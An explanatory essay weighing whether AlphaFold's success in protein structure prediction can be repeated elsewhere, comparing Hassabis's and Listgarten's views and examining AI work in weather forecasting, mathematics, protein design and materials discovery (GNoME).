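# Was AlphaFold's success a special case that AI cannot repeat in other sciences?

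## What AlphaFold was built on, and two views of what it shows

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that built it, entered the second version, AlphaFold2, in an international contest in 2020, and many of its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. A public database now offers predicted structures for 200 million proteins, according to *A new golden age of discovery*, a DeepMind essay (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). For this work, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

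Hassabis treats AlphaFold as a template that other fields can follow. Jennifer Listgarten, who works on machine learning and biology at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that protein structure prediction was an unusually favorable problem for AI and that very few others resemble it. Both arguments depend on the resources that were available for building AlphaFold2.

### The prediction problem

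A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure the shape, often by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, but a single structure can take months or years of work, far more than reading the sequence of amino acids. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that, with some exceptions, the sequence determines the folded shape, so a computer should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence.

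A protein chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by trying each in turn. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, give the usual illustration: a chain of 100 residues that tried shapes at random would need about 10^52 years to find the right one. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) put the number of possible shapes for a typical protein at roughly 10^300. Yet most small proteins fold within milliseconds or seconds. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this paradox in the 1960s. The modern explanation is that physical forces guide the chain towards low-energy states, so it never visits most of the possible shapes. Simulating those forces atom by atom is possible, but when Bouatta and colleagues wrote, such simulations had folded only small proteins of ten to 80 residues.

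### How AlphaFold2 gets from a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold2 relies instead on evidence from evolution. It first searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences, with one protein in each row and one position in the chain in each column. If positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein, a mutation at position 20 may spoil the fit, and the lineages that survive often carry a compensating change at position 85. Across many relatives, the two columns then vary together, which suggests that the positions are in contact.

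Biologists had this idea decades ago but for a long time could not make it work. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that comparing columns two at a time could not separate pairs that touch from pairs linked only indirectly. Methods that weighed all the pairs at once did much better from about 2010, and by 2017 neural networks could estimate distances from the hints. Earlier systems, including the first AlphaFold, then needed a separate procedure to build a shape from those distances. AlphaFold2 produces the structure within one network, so training can adjust every part of it to make the final structure more accurate.

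Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network that keeps two tables. One holds the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to represent how the two lie relative to each other. The tables pass through 48 blocks of processing, and in each block they update one another: columns that vary together change the entry for that pair, and the current picture of the pairs affects which parts of the alignment the network weighs most heavily. Each block also works on triangles of residues. Distances in space must obey

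d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k),

so if residue i is close to j, and j is close to k, then i cannot be far from k. The network has no such rule written into it. Its designers arranged the updates so that two sides of a triangle inform the third, which makes the rule easy to learn.

Another part of the network turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each residue as a free-floating rigid piece with a position and an orientation, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves them step by step. The chain can break during these steps, which lets every region adjust at the same time. The network then repeats the process with its result as the new starting point. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from these passes to see how a prediction develops. For the protein LmrP, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks of the network. The predicted shape of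 ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, changed several times and needed nearly the network's full depth. The network also estimates how reliable the coordinates of each residue are.

Training compares the network's output with a measured structure. It aligns the two at one residue, measures how far each atom is from its true position (with a cap on large errors), and repeats this for the other residues. The main training objective is to minimise the average of these errors, and it includes no free-energy term. A conventional physics program tidies the final structure but does not make it more accurate. As Bouatta and colleagues observe, the system is therefore best understood as a predictor of what a protein looks like under the conditions laboratories tend to use to crystallise proteins.

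### What it learned from

The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive in which laboratories deposit them. Hassabis puts its size at about 170,000 structures. Jumper and colleagues trained the network on somewhat fewer, because they used only those released by the end of April 2018. Listgarten (2023), in a preprint of *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT*, quotes an estimate that regenerating a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, and regenerating the whole archive at that time about $20 billion. The quality of the data also mattered. Griffin and colleagues credit the journals, which required deposition for publication, and the archive's professional curators, who set standards for the data.

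AlphaFold2 also learned from protein sequences whose structures nobody had measured. Jumper's team trained a first version of the network, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 of these sequences, and kept its most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from the PDB. This improved accuracy considerably, although training on the PDB alone had already given good results.

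AlphaFold also relied on the protein sequences that go into its alignments, which accounts of its data often leave out. The team assembled one database covering 2.2 billion protein sequences. When they removed it and another large collection of sequences from environmental samples, the average score on the 2020 contest proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Accuracy also drops steeply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Another field with 170,000 good measurements might still have nothing like these sequences, which are far more numerous and much cheaper to obtain than protein structures. Computing power seems to have been a smaller obstacle, since training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips.

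### CASP and the result of 2020

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress on protein structure prediction that did not hold up in practice. Some of them may have been "predicting" structures they already knew. In response, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still measuring or have measured but not released. Contestants typically have three weeks to send in predictions. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing which group made which prediction.

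The main score, GDT_TS, takes the central carbon atom of each residue and asks how close the prediction puts it to the measured position:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across.) A model that places 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score about 84. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide in which 20 means the model is largely random, 50 means the overall arrangement is right, and 95 or more means the model is as good as one built from experimental data.

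At CASP in 1994, predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random, and progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016. In 2016 the best median score in the hardest category was about 40. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 over all categories. AlphaFold2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

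One assessor remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data from a membrane protein whose structure they had been unable to solve for almost ten years, so there was no known structure to copy. They entered the protein in the contest, and AlphaFold2's prediction was good enough to let them solve the structure. The system did poorly on five of roughly 100 targets, three of which were parts of larger complexes. It remained accurate outside the contest, where Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newly deposited protein chains without a close relative in the training data.

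Moult concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains. That left open how proteins move, fold and interact with their many partners. But Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that the original task was largely complete by the time DeepMind broke up the team.

### AlphaFold as a template

Hassabis sees AlphaFold as a continuation of DeepMind's work on games. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many for any computer to examine, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. In his view, AlphaFold succeeded with proteins in the same way, by learning the regularities of an enormous space and then examining only a tiny part of it.

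In a conversation with a senior Google executive, published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis listed three features that make a problem suitable for current AI. The problem should come down to a search through a huge space of combinations. It should have a clear objective to minimise or maximise, such as a game's score or the free energy of a physical system. It should also have enough data to learn what the space looks like, or a simulator (a program that computes how the system behaves) to generate more data, and ideally both. "It turns out a lot of problems fit that description," he said.

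DeepMind also wants the problem to matter. Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree and looks for "root node" problems, whose solution would open new branches of research. He counts fusion energy, weather, mathematics and materials design among them, and DeepMind has worked on all four. Its GNoME system, for instance, proposes new crystals. Kohli, who set up the company's science programme, adds in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that he wants only problems that scientists agree will resist ordinary methods for another decade. He writes that protein folding had "all the right ingredients".

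AlphaFold resembles AlphaGo only loosely. AlphaGo started from records of human games but became stronger than any human by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules of Go are enough to simulate any game perfectly and decide who won. Biologists had to pay to measure protein structures one at a time. Bouatta and colleagues note that the structures in the archive are a tiny fraction of possible shapes, and that it was fortunate they covered the common folds well enough. AlphaFold2 also doesn't search as AlphaGo does. It needs its objective only during training, when its predictions can be compared with measured structures. Once trained, it produces coordinates directly, without ranking alternatives by their free energy.

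Hassabis also has a broader reason for optimism. In his Nobel lecture, he conjectured that any pattern found in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", without a quantum computer. He argues that planetary orbits, mountains and the behaviour of cells all have stable structures that evolved or survived over time, and that whatever process shaped them should leave regularities that a neural network can learn. He still expects some problems to remain intractable. Even if the conjecture is right, it is little help in identifying which problems AI can solve now, because the measurements needed to learn a pattern may not exist yet.

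"Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," he told Manyika, conceding that, in his view, AI systems could not yet do it. He distinguished solving a difficult problem from coming up with a conjecture worth solving, and suggested testing a system by giving it only what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He expected hypotheses to come from human experts for the next decade or so. Kohli, writing in the same journal issue, was more hopeful, and cited promising laboratory tests of hypotheses that Google's "AI co-scientist" had generated.

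### AlphaFold as an exception

Listgarten (2024), in the published version of *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT*, calls AlphaFold2 a fantastic feat and expects AI to go on speeding up science, but she objects to treating it as typical. Scientists could easily define protein structure prediction in numbers, and decades of slow, expensive collection had given them enough data to train a complex model. They could also measure accuracy on proteins held back from training, with a score that was precise, easy to interpret and relevant to most of the intended uses. She calls the problem "arguably, the only challenge in biology, or possibly in all the sciences" that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully. She adds that the most interesting questions may not have been formulated yet, and Hassabis concedes something similar.

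Her figures on data support part of this. A public collection of captioned images contains nearly six billion examples, while an open database of organic chemical reactions contains 2.5 million. For RNA, a chain molecule that also folds into shapes, there were 1,663 known structures in 2022. The RNA figure is especially strong evidence because the task and the score can be almost the same as for proteins, but there are about a hundredth as many measured structures. The word "only" is harder to defend, because Listgarten relies on her judgement as an experienced researcher rather than a survey of candidate problems.

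Could AI itself fill the gaps, by generating the missing data? Listgarten compares this hope to a perpetual motion machine. A model's output reflects the data it learned from and the assumptions its designers built in. If someone feeds that output back into the same model, with the same objective, nothing new has entered. Information theory has a theorem that fits the argument, the data processing inequality. Let X be what scientists want to know, D their measurements, and D′ anything that a computer produces from D alone. Then

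I(X; D′) ≤ I(X; D),

where I(X; D) is the amount of information that D carries about X. Processing can lose information about X but cannot add any.

Listgarten's argument applies only to closed loops, in which a model learns from its own output and nothing else. Her test for any proposal to generate missing data is to ask where the new information comes from, and she describes several possible sources. Researchers can build in something they know, for example that rotating a protein doesn't change what it is. They can also use a physics simulation or a second model trained on different data, or filter the output with an outside procedure. In her view, AlphaFold2's training on its own predictions doesn't break the rule, because the 350,000 sequences were real even though the structures paired with them were predicted. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo's training on games against itself is legitimate,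 because the rules of Go decide the winner independently of the network. Her argument is therefore compatible with the simulators on Hassabis's list, but it rules out the idea that a field can make up for a shortage of data using only a model's own output.

Noble (2024), in *Response to "The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data"*, agrees with her that protein folding is an outlier, both in how precisely the problem can be stated and in how much good data exists. He disagrees about the future supply of data. As sequencing becomes cheaper and more useful in medicine, he expects it to make economic sense to sequence everyone's genome. At 30 million distinctive bases per person, the 300 million people of the United States would yield 9 × 10^15 bases, which he compares to the 400 terabytes of web text in Common Crawl, a standard source for training language models. The real gain would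 be smaller, because people share many of their genetic variants. Privacy is also an obstacle, and he proposes, among other things, training models across several national databases while each keeps control of its own records.

Even so, Noble's projection includes a large amount of genome data but no test like CASP. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the machine learning researcher Antonio Orvieto argues that without a way to measure progress, the field of DNA modeling might end up with very large models that can do little more than existing ones, and no clear reason for having built them as it did.

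### Two lists that nearly coincide

Set side by side, the two accounts of why AlphaFold worked are hard to tell apart.

| | Hassabis and Manyika | Listgarten | Protein structure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A huge space of combinations | Not listed | About 10^300 shapes for a typical protein |
| Goal | A clear objective | A problem that is easy to define in numbers | Match the measured positions of the atoms |
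| Data | Enough data, or a good simulator | Enough existing data | About 170,000 structures, plus billions of sequences |
| Test | Not listed separately | A precise score on held-out cases | CASP |

Bouatta and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, had already compared proteins with Go in 2021 under nearly the same headings, and remarked that a well-defined objective is unusual in biology. DeepMind's own writers, Griffin and colleagues, concede that scientists have long had too little data about most parts of nature and society, that CASP is hard to replicate quickly, and that a problem often suits AI in principle but has to wait until the inputs exist.

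The most important difference seems to be in the last row. Hassabis asks for an objective, and Listgarten also asks for a test that reflects what scientists will use the answer for. This difference hardly mattered for proteins, because AlphaFold2 learned to reproduce measured structures and CASP then scored it on other measured structures. In many fields, the available objective is only a proxy, an easily computed quantity that stands in for the one scientists care about. A system can then score very well on its objective and still be of little use in the laboratory.

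The rest of the dispute is about how many problems meet the conditions. Hassabis says a lot do and Listgarten says very few, but neither has counted. The record of other fields since 2020 is a better guide than either estimate. It can help show whether the method works elsewhere when a field already has the data and a reliable test, whether simulators, new experiments or money can supply one of these if it is missing, and whether better predictions make science itself go faster.

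## Where data or a reliable test already existed: weather, mathematics and protein design

By 2020, weather forecasting, mathematics and protein design had some of the resources that AlphaFold2 needed. Forecasters had a long record of the atmosphere and could check their predictions within days. Mathematicians had programs that could verify a proof, and protein designers had the PDB.

### Weather

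A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, which forecasting centres fill by data assimilation. They take a recent forecast for the present moment and correct it where it disagrees with the latest observations. A reanalysis applies this procedure to decades of old observations to produce a complete record, with values for temperature, wind and pressure even where nobody measured them.

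Most AI weather models learned from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), usually using data from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 did for these models what the PDB did for AlphaFold, although much of its data is computed rather than measured. Using computed data is legitimate by Listgarten's test, because the physics equations add information that the observations lack.

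Every weather forecast is a blind test that anyone can score once the day it predicts has passed, so the field didn't need an organised contest like CASP. Griffin and colleagues report that DeepMind's weather team first scored its model on a few key variables and, once it did well enough on those, on more than 1,300 measures. The choice of score still matters, because a model can do well on such measures by being vague. A forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for predicting a storm where none occurred and once for missing the real one, so a blurry forecast can score better. The team therefore also tested the model on practical tasks such as tracking cyclones.

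A learned model replaces the physics equations with a neural network. WeatherNext Cyclones, DeepMind's hurricane model, takes the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the atmosphere six hours from now. It then treats this prediction as the present and repeats the step:

X(t+1) = f(X(t), X(t−1), z)

X(t) is the state of the atmosphere at step t, f is the network and z is random noise. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. A referee's summary in the *Peer Review File, Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) lists six variables at each of 13 levels of the atmosphere and six more at the surface. On a grid of about a million cells, that is about 87 million numbers per step.

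Different noise gives a different forecast, so many runs produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. In training, the model makes two forecasts, x1 and x2, and the objective compares them with the true value y:

score = (|x1 − y| + |x2 − y|) / 2 − |x1 − x2| / 2

A lower score is better. If the temperature turns out to be 30°C, a pair of forecasts of 28°C and 32°C scores 0, while two forecasts of 28°C score 2. Over many cases, the model scores best when its forecasts vary as much as the weather does. Many earlier AI models were trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast, which favours the average of the possible outcomes and so understates extremes.

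Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this gain to a decade of ordinary progress. The tests used storms from 2023 and 2024, but the model has also done well at forecasting storms as they happened. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using it in official forecasts in 2025. That year it helped the center predict five days ahead, with about 80% confidence, that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

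The 2026 season is a harder comparison because DeepMind's model is measured against the center's official forecast, which human experts refine. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives scores up to September 6. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as good as the official ones, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than either. DeepMind's forecasts can also change sharply from one run to the next, whereas the center's forecasters prefer gradual changes because evacuations depend on their advice.

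AI models trained only on reanalysis data had forecast storm intensity poorly. DeepMind's researchers told Lapointe (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*, that an early model predicted storm tracks well but struggled with intensity. They fixed this by also training on an expert database of nearly 5,000 historical storms. ECMWF's AI model had a similar fault, and Lowry writes that its intensity forecasts in 2025 were worse than quoting the historical average. ECMWF has since added a second learned model to correct those forecasts, which cut the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on storms from 2025.

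Specialists disagree most about weather more extreme than anything in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. Three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, were mostly more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model in ordinary conditions, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped at the most extreme value in their training data.

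Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it estimate an average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based model produces one particular outcome, which can be extreme. They instead compared ensembles from both kinds of model on heat records over land in 2022. For each forecast they took the probability p that a record would be broken, set o to 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and averaged (p − o)². For forecasts three days ahead, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a score 24% lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which means its probabilities were more accurate. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, but only 9% to 17% were hotter than every forecast from WeatherNext 2. After a simple statistical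 correction, the physics-based ensemble matched WeatherNext 2 on this last measure, but its probabilities were still worse.

The result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the AI models against the operational analysis, on which developers had tuned the models, the models won clearly. They won less consistently against ERA5. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, WeatherNext 2 was still ahead on records, by 10% at a lead time of three days and 19% at three and a half days.

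For heat, Wessel and colleagues have the better comparison, and it counts against the prediction by Zhang and colleagues that ensembles trained on the same data would probably share the problem. But it covers only one year and one variable, so it doesn't address the cold and wind records. Wessel and colleagues also say the question remains open for extreme rain and for cyclones beyond the historical record. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a test on 178 tropical cyclones, found that operational AI ensembles had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally.

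Most AI forecasts still need physics models, because they start from an estimate of the atmosphere that a physics-based system has assembled, and they inherit its errors. DeepMind's newer *WeatherNext 3* reduces this dependence by adding recent satellite images and learning from station measurements, and a few other models forecast directly from observations. One referee of the hurricane paper worried that it might give the impression of a "solved problem" while some public weather services were losing their funding. The observations and the storm database both depend on such services.

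### Mathematics

Mathematics had no archive comparable to ERA5 in a form that a computer could check, because most proofs are written in ordinary prose. A small fraction are written in formal languages such as Lean, in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Lean's automatic checker either accepts or rejects a proof.

DeepMind's AlphaProof used the proof checker Lean to make up for a lack of formal proofs to train on. Kohli explains that his colleagues first trained a language model to translate problems from prose into Lean, which produced a large library of formal statements without proofs. AlphaProof then searched through possible steps to prove or disprove each statement. When Lean accepted a proof, the system trained on it and got better at harder problems. Mistranslated problems could still be useful, since they were usually precise statements that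 AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. It worked through millions of problems over several weeks, and during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it also practised on variations of the contest problems. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six contest problems, which is silver-medal standard.

Lean rejects the wrong proofs, so the training examples contain information that was not in the model when it generated them. The process therefore differs from the closed loop that Listgarten warned about, although it looks similar.

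AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, needs only a way to score answers. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. This suits problems in which a better answer is easy to recognise. One example is finding a large set of points with no three in a line, since a program can check the condition and count the points. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

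General models went much further in late 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean followed a day later. In December Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). A formal version of that proof has also passed automatic checkers.

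These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI needs a curated archive of solved cases like the PDB, because nobody had spent decades collecting answers to problems of this kind. The models had, however, learned from a vast amount of human writing, and even AlphaProof began with a language model trained on text. Checkers may have played a part in training OpenAI's models, but Lean's role in the local smoothing proof resembled that of CASP, because it confirmed an answer that already existed.

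Few other sciences can copy this, because they usually need experiments to establish whether a result is correct. Even in mathematics, a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure the statement means what mathematicians intended. Kohli describes a similar difficulty in science generally, where AI agents tend to find solutions that violate scientists' unstated assumptions.

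A correct proof can also leave people with little understanding. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, complain in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video in which an author explains the work. AlphaEvolve has an advantage here because its solutions are programs that people can read. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano worked with DeepMind to evaluate AlphaEvolve on further problems.

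People also chose the questions. The local smoothing conjecture and the invariant subspace problem were famous long before any AI system could attempt them. Kohli expects scientists to spend less time solving puzzles and more time posing them. These proofs fit that division of labour, but they don't show whether AI could pose good questions itself.

### Protein design

Protein design reverses the problem that AlphaFold2 solved. The designer starts with a shape or a task and looks for an amino acid sequence that will produce it. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington has worked on this since the late 1990s. An early success was Top7, a 93-residue protein with a fold unlike any in the PDB. As Durrani recounted in *Chemistry World* in 2024, its measured structure almost exactly matched the design, but the protein did nothing. In 2008 the laboratory designed enzymes that worked,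 but only weakly.

After AlphaFold2 appeared, Minkyung Baek, then in Baker's laboratory, used some of its ideas to build a predictor called RoseTTAFold. The group then turned RoseTTAFold into RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins. They took known protein structures, moved and rotated the residues at random in many small steps until little of the original shape remained, and trained the network to reverse these changes. The trained network can start from a random arrangement of residues and adjust it step by step into a plausible new protein. If it does this around a target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus, the new protein takes on a shape that fits the target.

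RFdiffusion produces only the backbone. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into it. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 then predicts the shape of each sequence, and the designers discard those that don't match the backbone. This is much cheaper than making every candidate, but a predicted shape is only indirect evidence that a design works. RFdiffusion and the predictor learned from many of the same structures, so they may make the same errors, and only a laboratory test can show whether a protein binds to its target.

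Laboratory results for binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, have improved quickly. Watson, Juergens and colleagues reported in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023) that 19% of the binders they tested worked. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues reported an average success rate of 46%, with rates for individual targets from 10% to 100%. Their method effectively uses AlphaFold2 in reverse, adjusting a sequence until the network confidently predicts that the protein will bind. The two studies used different targets and tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But a laboratory can now often find a binder by making dozens of proteins rather than thousands.

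Enzymes are harder to design. A binder only has to fit its target and stay there, whereas an enzyme has to hold a molecule in exactly the right position, help it through a reaction that may have several steps, and release the product. Predicting one static shape is little help in judging whether a design will do this. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), Lauko, Pellock and colleagues therefore combined RFdiffusion with a check on whether the crucial atoms would stay in place at each stage of the reaction. They measured catalytic efficiency, which is how fast an enzyme works when its starting material is scarce. Their best enzyme reached 2.2 × 10^5 per molar per second. That is a large advance on the designs of 2008, but the fastest natural enzymes are more than a hundred times as efficient.

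Protein design looks more like an extension of AlphaFold's success than an independent case. RFdiffusion was trained on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), and BindCraft uses AlphaFold2. DeepMind's design system AlphaProteo was trained on the PDB and more than 100 million AlphaFold2 predictions. These systems still achieve something different from AlphaFold, because they design working proteins that nature never produced. But their success adds little evidence that other fields have the data they need.

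The archive's size may also matter less than it seems. Durrani cites an analysis by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, which found that AlphaFold2's design needs only 1% of the PDB's data to beat the first AlphaFold. Jumper concludes that building knowledge of proteins into the network was worth about 100 times as much data. That 1% is fewer than 2,000 structures, roughly the number available for RNA. But the first AlphaFold was much less accurate than AlphaFold2. Jumper also called the results of AlphaFold2's successor, AlphaFold3, "more hit and miss" on molecules such as RNA, mainly because there is less data to learn from.

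## Where data or a reliable test was missing: materials and cells

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) is about as large as the PDB, with roughly 200,000 entries, mostly from experiments. But because it records crystals that people have made, it has no examples of crystals that cannot be made, and the field had no equivalent of CASP for new inorganic crystals. Cell biologists have measurements from many millions of cells, but far fewer of these show how a cell responds to a change, and researchers disagree about how to score predictions.

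### GNoME's predicted crystals

DeepMind's GNoME uses a simulator to produce the data it lacks. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, began with a neural network trained on about 69,000 examples from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, to estimate a crystal's energy. They generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and others by trying 100 random arrangements of the atoms in each chemical formula. The network picked out the promising candidates, and the team calculated their energies with density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method that is more reliable than the network but much slower. They added these results to the training data and repeated the process.

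Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% for the first method, and from under 3% to 33% for the second. DFT supplies information that the network doesn't have, so the process isn't the closed loop that Listgarten warned about.

"Stable" has a narrow meaning here. A crystal may be able to lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds of the same elements, so the test compares it with the best alternative:

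ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best mixture of competing compounds)

Both energies are per atom, and the mixture has the same overall composition as the crystal. If ΔE is negative, the crystal has a lower energy than any material or mixture of that composition already in the database. The calculation applies at absolute zero and doesn't address how to make the crystal. A crystal can also exist when ΔE is positive. Diamond's ΔE is positive because graphite has a slightly lower energy.

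GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 were still stable when also compared with one another. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals by the same standard. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, a DeepMind announcement by Merchant and Cubuk (2023), described the 2.2 million as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

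Cheetham and Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, checked some of the entries by hand in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They picked ten at random from the stable set and found a matching structure in the ICSD for every one, usually a more symmetrical version. They also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the actinium isotope they discuss. They had not yet found a strikingly novel compound but expected the list to contain some.

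Their main objection concerns pairs of similar metals. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO2, contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and almost the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). GNoME's structure gives each metal its own set of positions, but in a real crystal the two would almost certainly be scattered at random over the same positions. The crystal would then have the structure of La2SeO2, which chemists have known for decades, with a mix of terbium and samarium in place of lanthanum.

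A rough calculation shows why heat matters. At temperature T, a crystal settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS,

where S is the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible. DFT at absolute zero includes only E. Mixing two metals half and half adds entropy of k ln 2 per metal atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO2 are metals, so at room temperature (300 K) disorder lowers the free energy by

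(2/5) × k × 300 K × ln 2 ≈ 0.007 electronvolts per atom.

An ordered arrangement persists only if it saves more energy than that. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) gives DFT results for 23 GNoME entries containing similar elements. Scrambling their order raised their energy by a median of only 0.0001 electronvolts per atom, about a seventieth of the benefit of disorder in this example. For ten crystals from experiments, the median increase was 0.036, enough to keep them ordered. The 23 entries came from a group that already looked suspicious, so they don't show how common the problem is.

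The ordered version of TbSmSeO2 may well have the lowest energy at absolute zero, as DFT predicts. But that energy is only a proxy for whether chemists can make a new compound, and the search finds entries that satisfy the proxy without being new compounds. Replacing terbium with a similar metal, or changing the proportions, gives a new formula and possibly another "stable" entry, but a chemist would consider it one more blend of a known compound.

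Later estimates suggest that such cases are common. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a network on the ICSD to predict from a formula whether different elements would share positions. It was right for 90% of the ICSD crystals held back for testing. The network classed 80–84% of GNoME's entries as probably disordered, compared with 39–47% of computed entries in the Materials Project. Jakob and colleagues warn that the GNoME figure is uncertain because GNoME's formulas are unlike those the network learned from. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) gives a far lower figure, 0.73% of a GNoME sample, but this is a lower bound because it counts only entries that match a disordered crystal already on record.

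DeepMind's best evidence is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. GNoME worked from databases as they stood in March 2021, so this resembles a blind test. The Materials Project added 3,182 compositions after that date. GNoME's predictions included 2,202 of them, and 91% of those matched in structure. GNoME therefore predicted much of what other researchers went on to add, but these figures are little help in estimating how many of its other predictions would work, because nobody tried to make a random sample of them. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by "all claims" in the paper.

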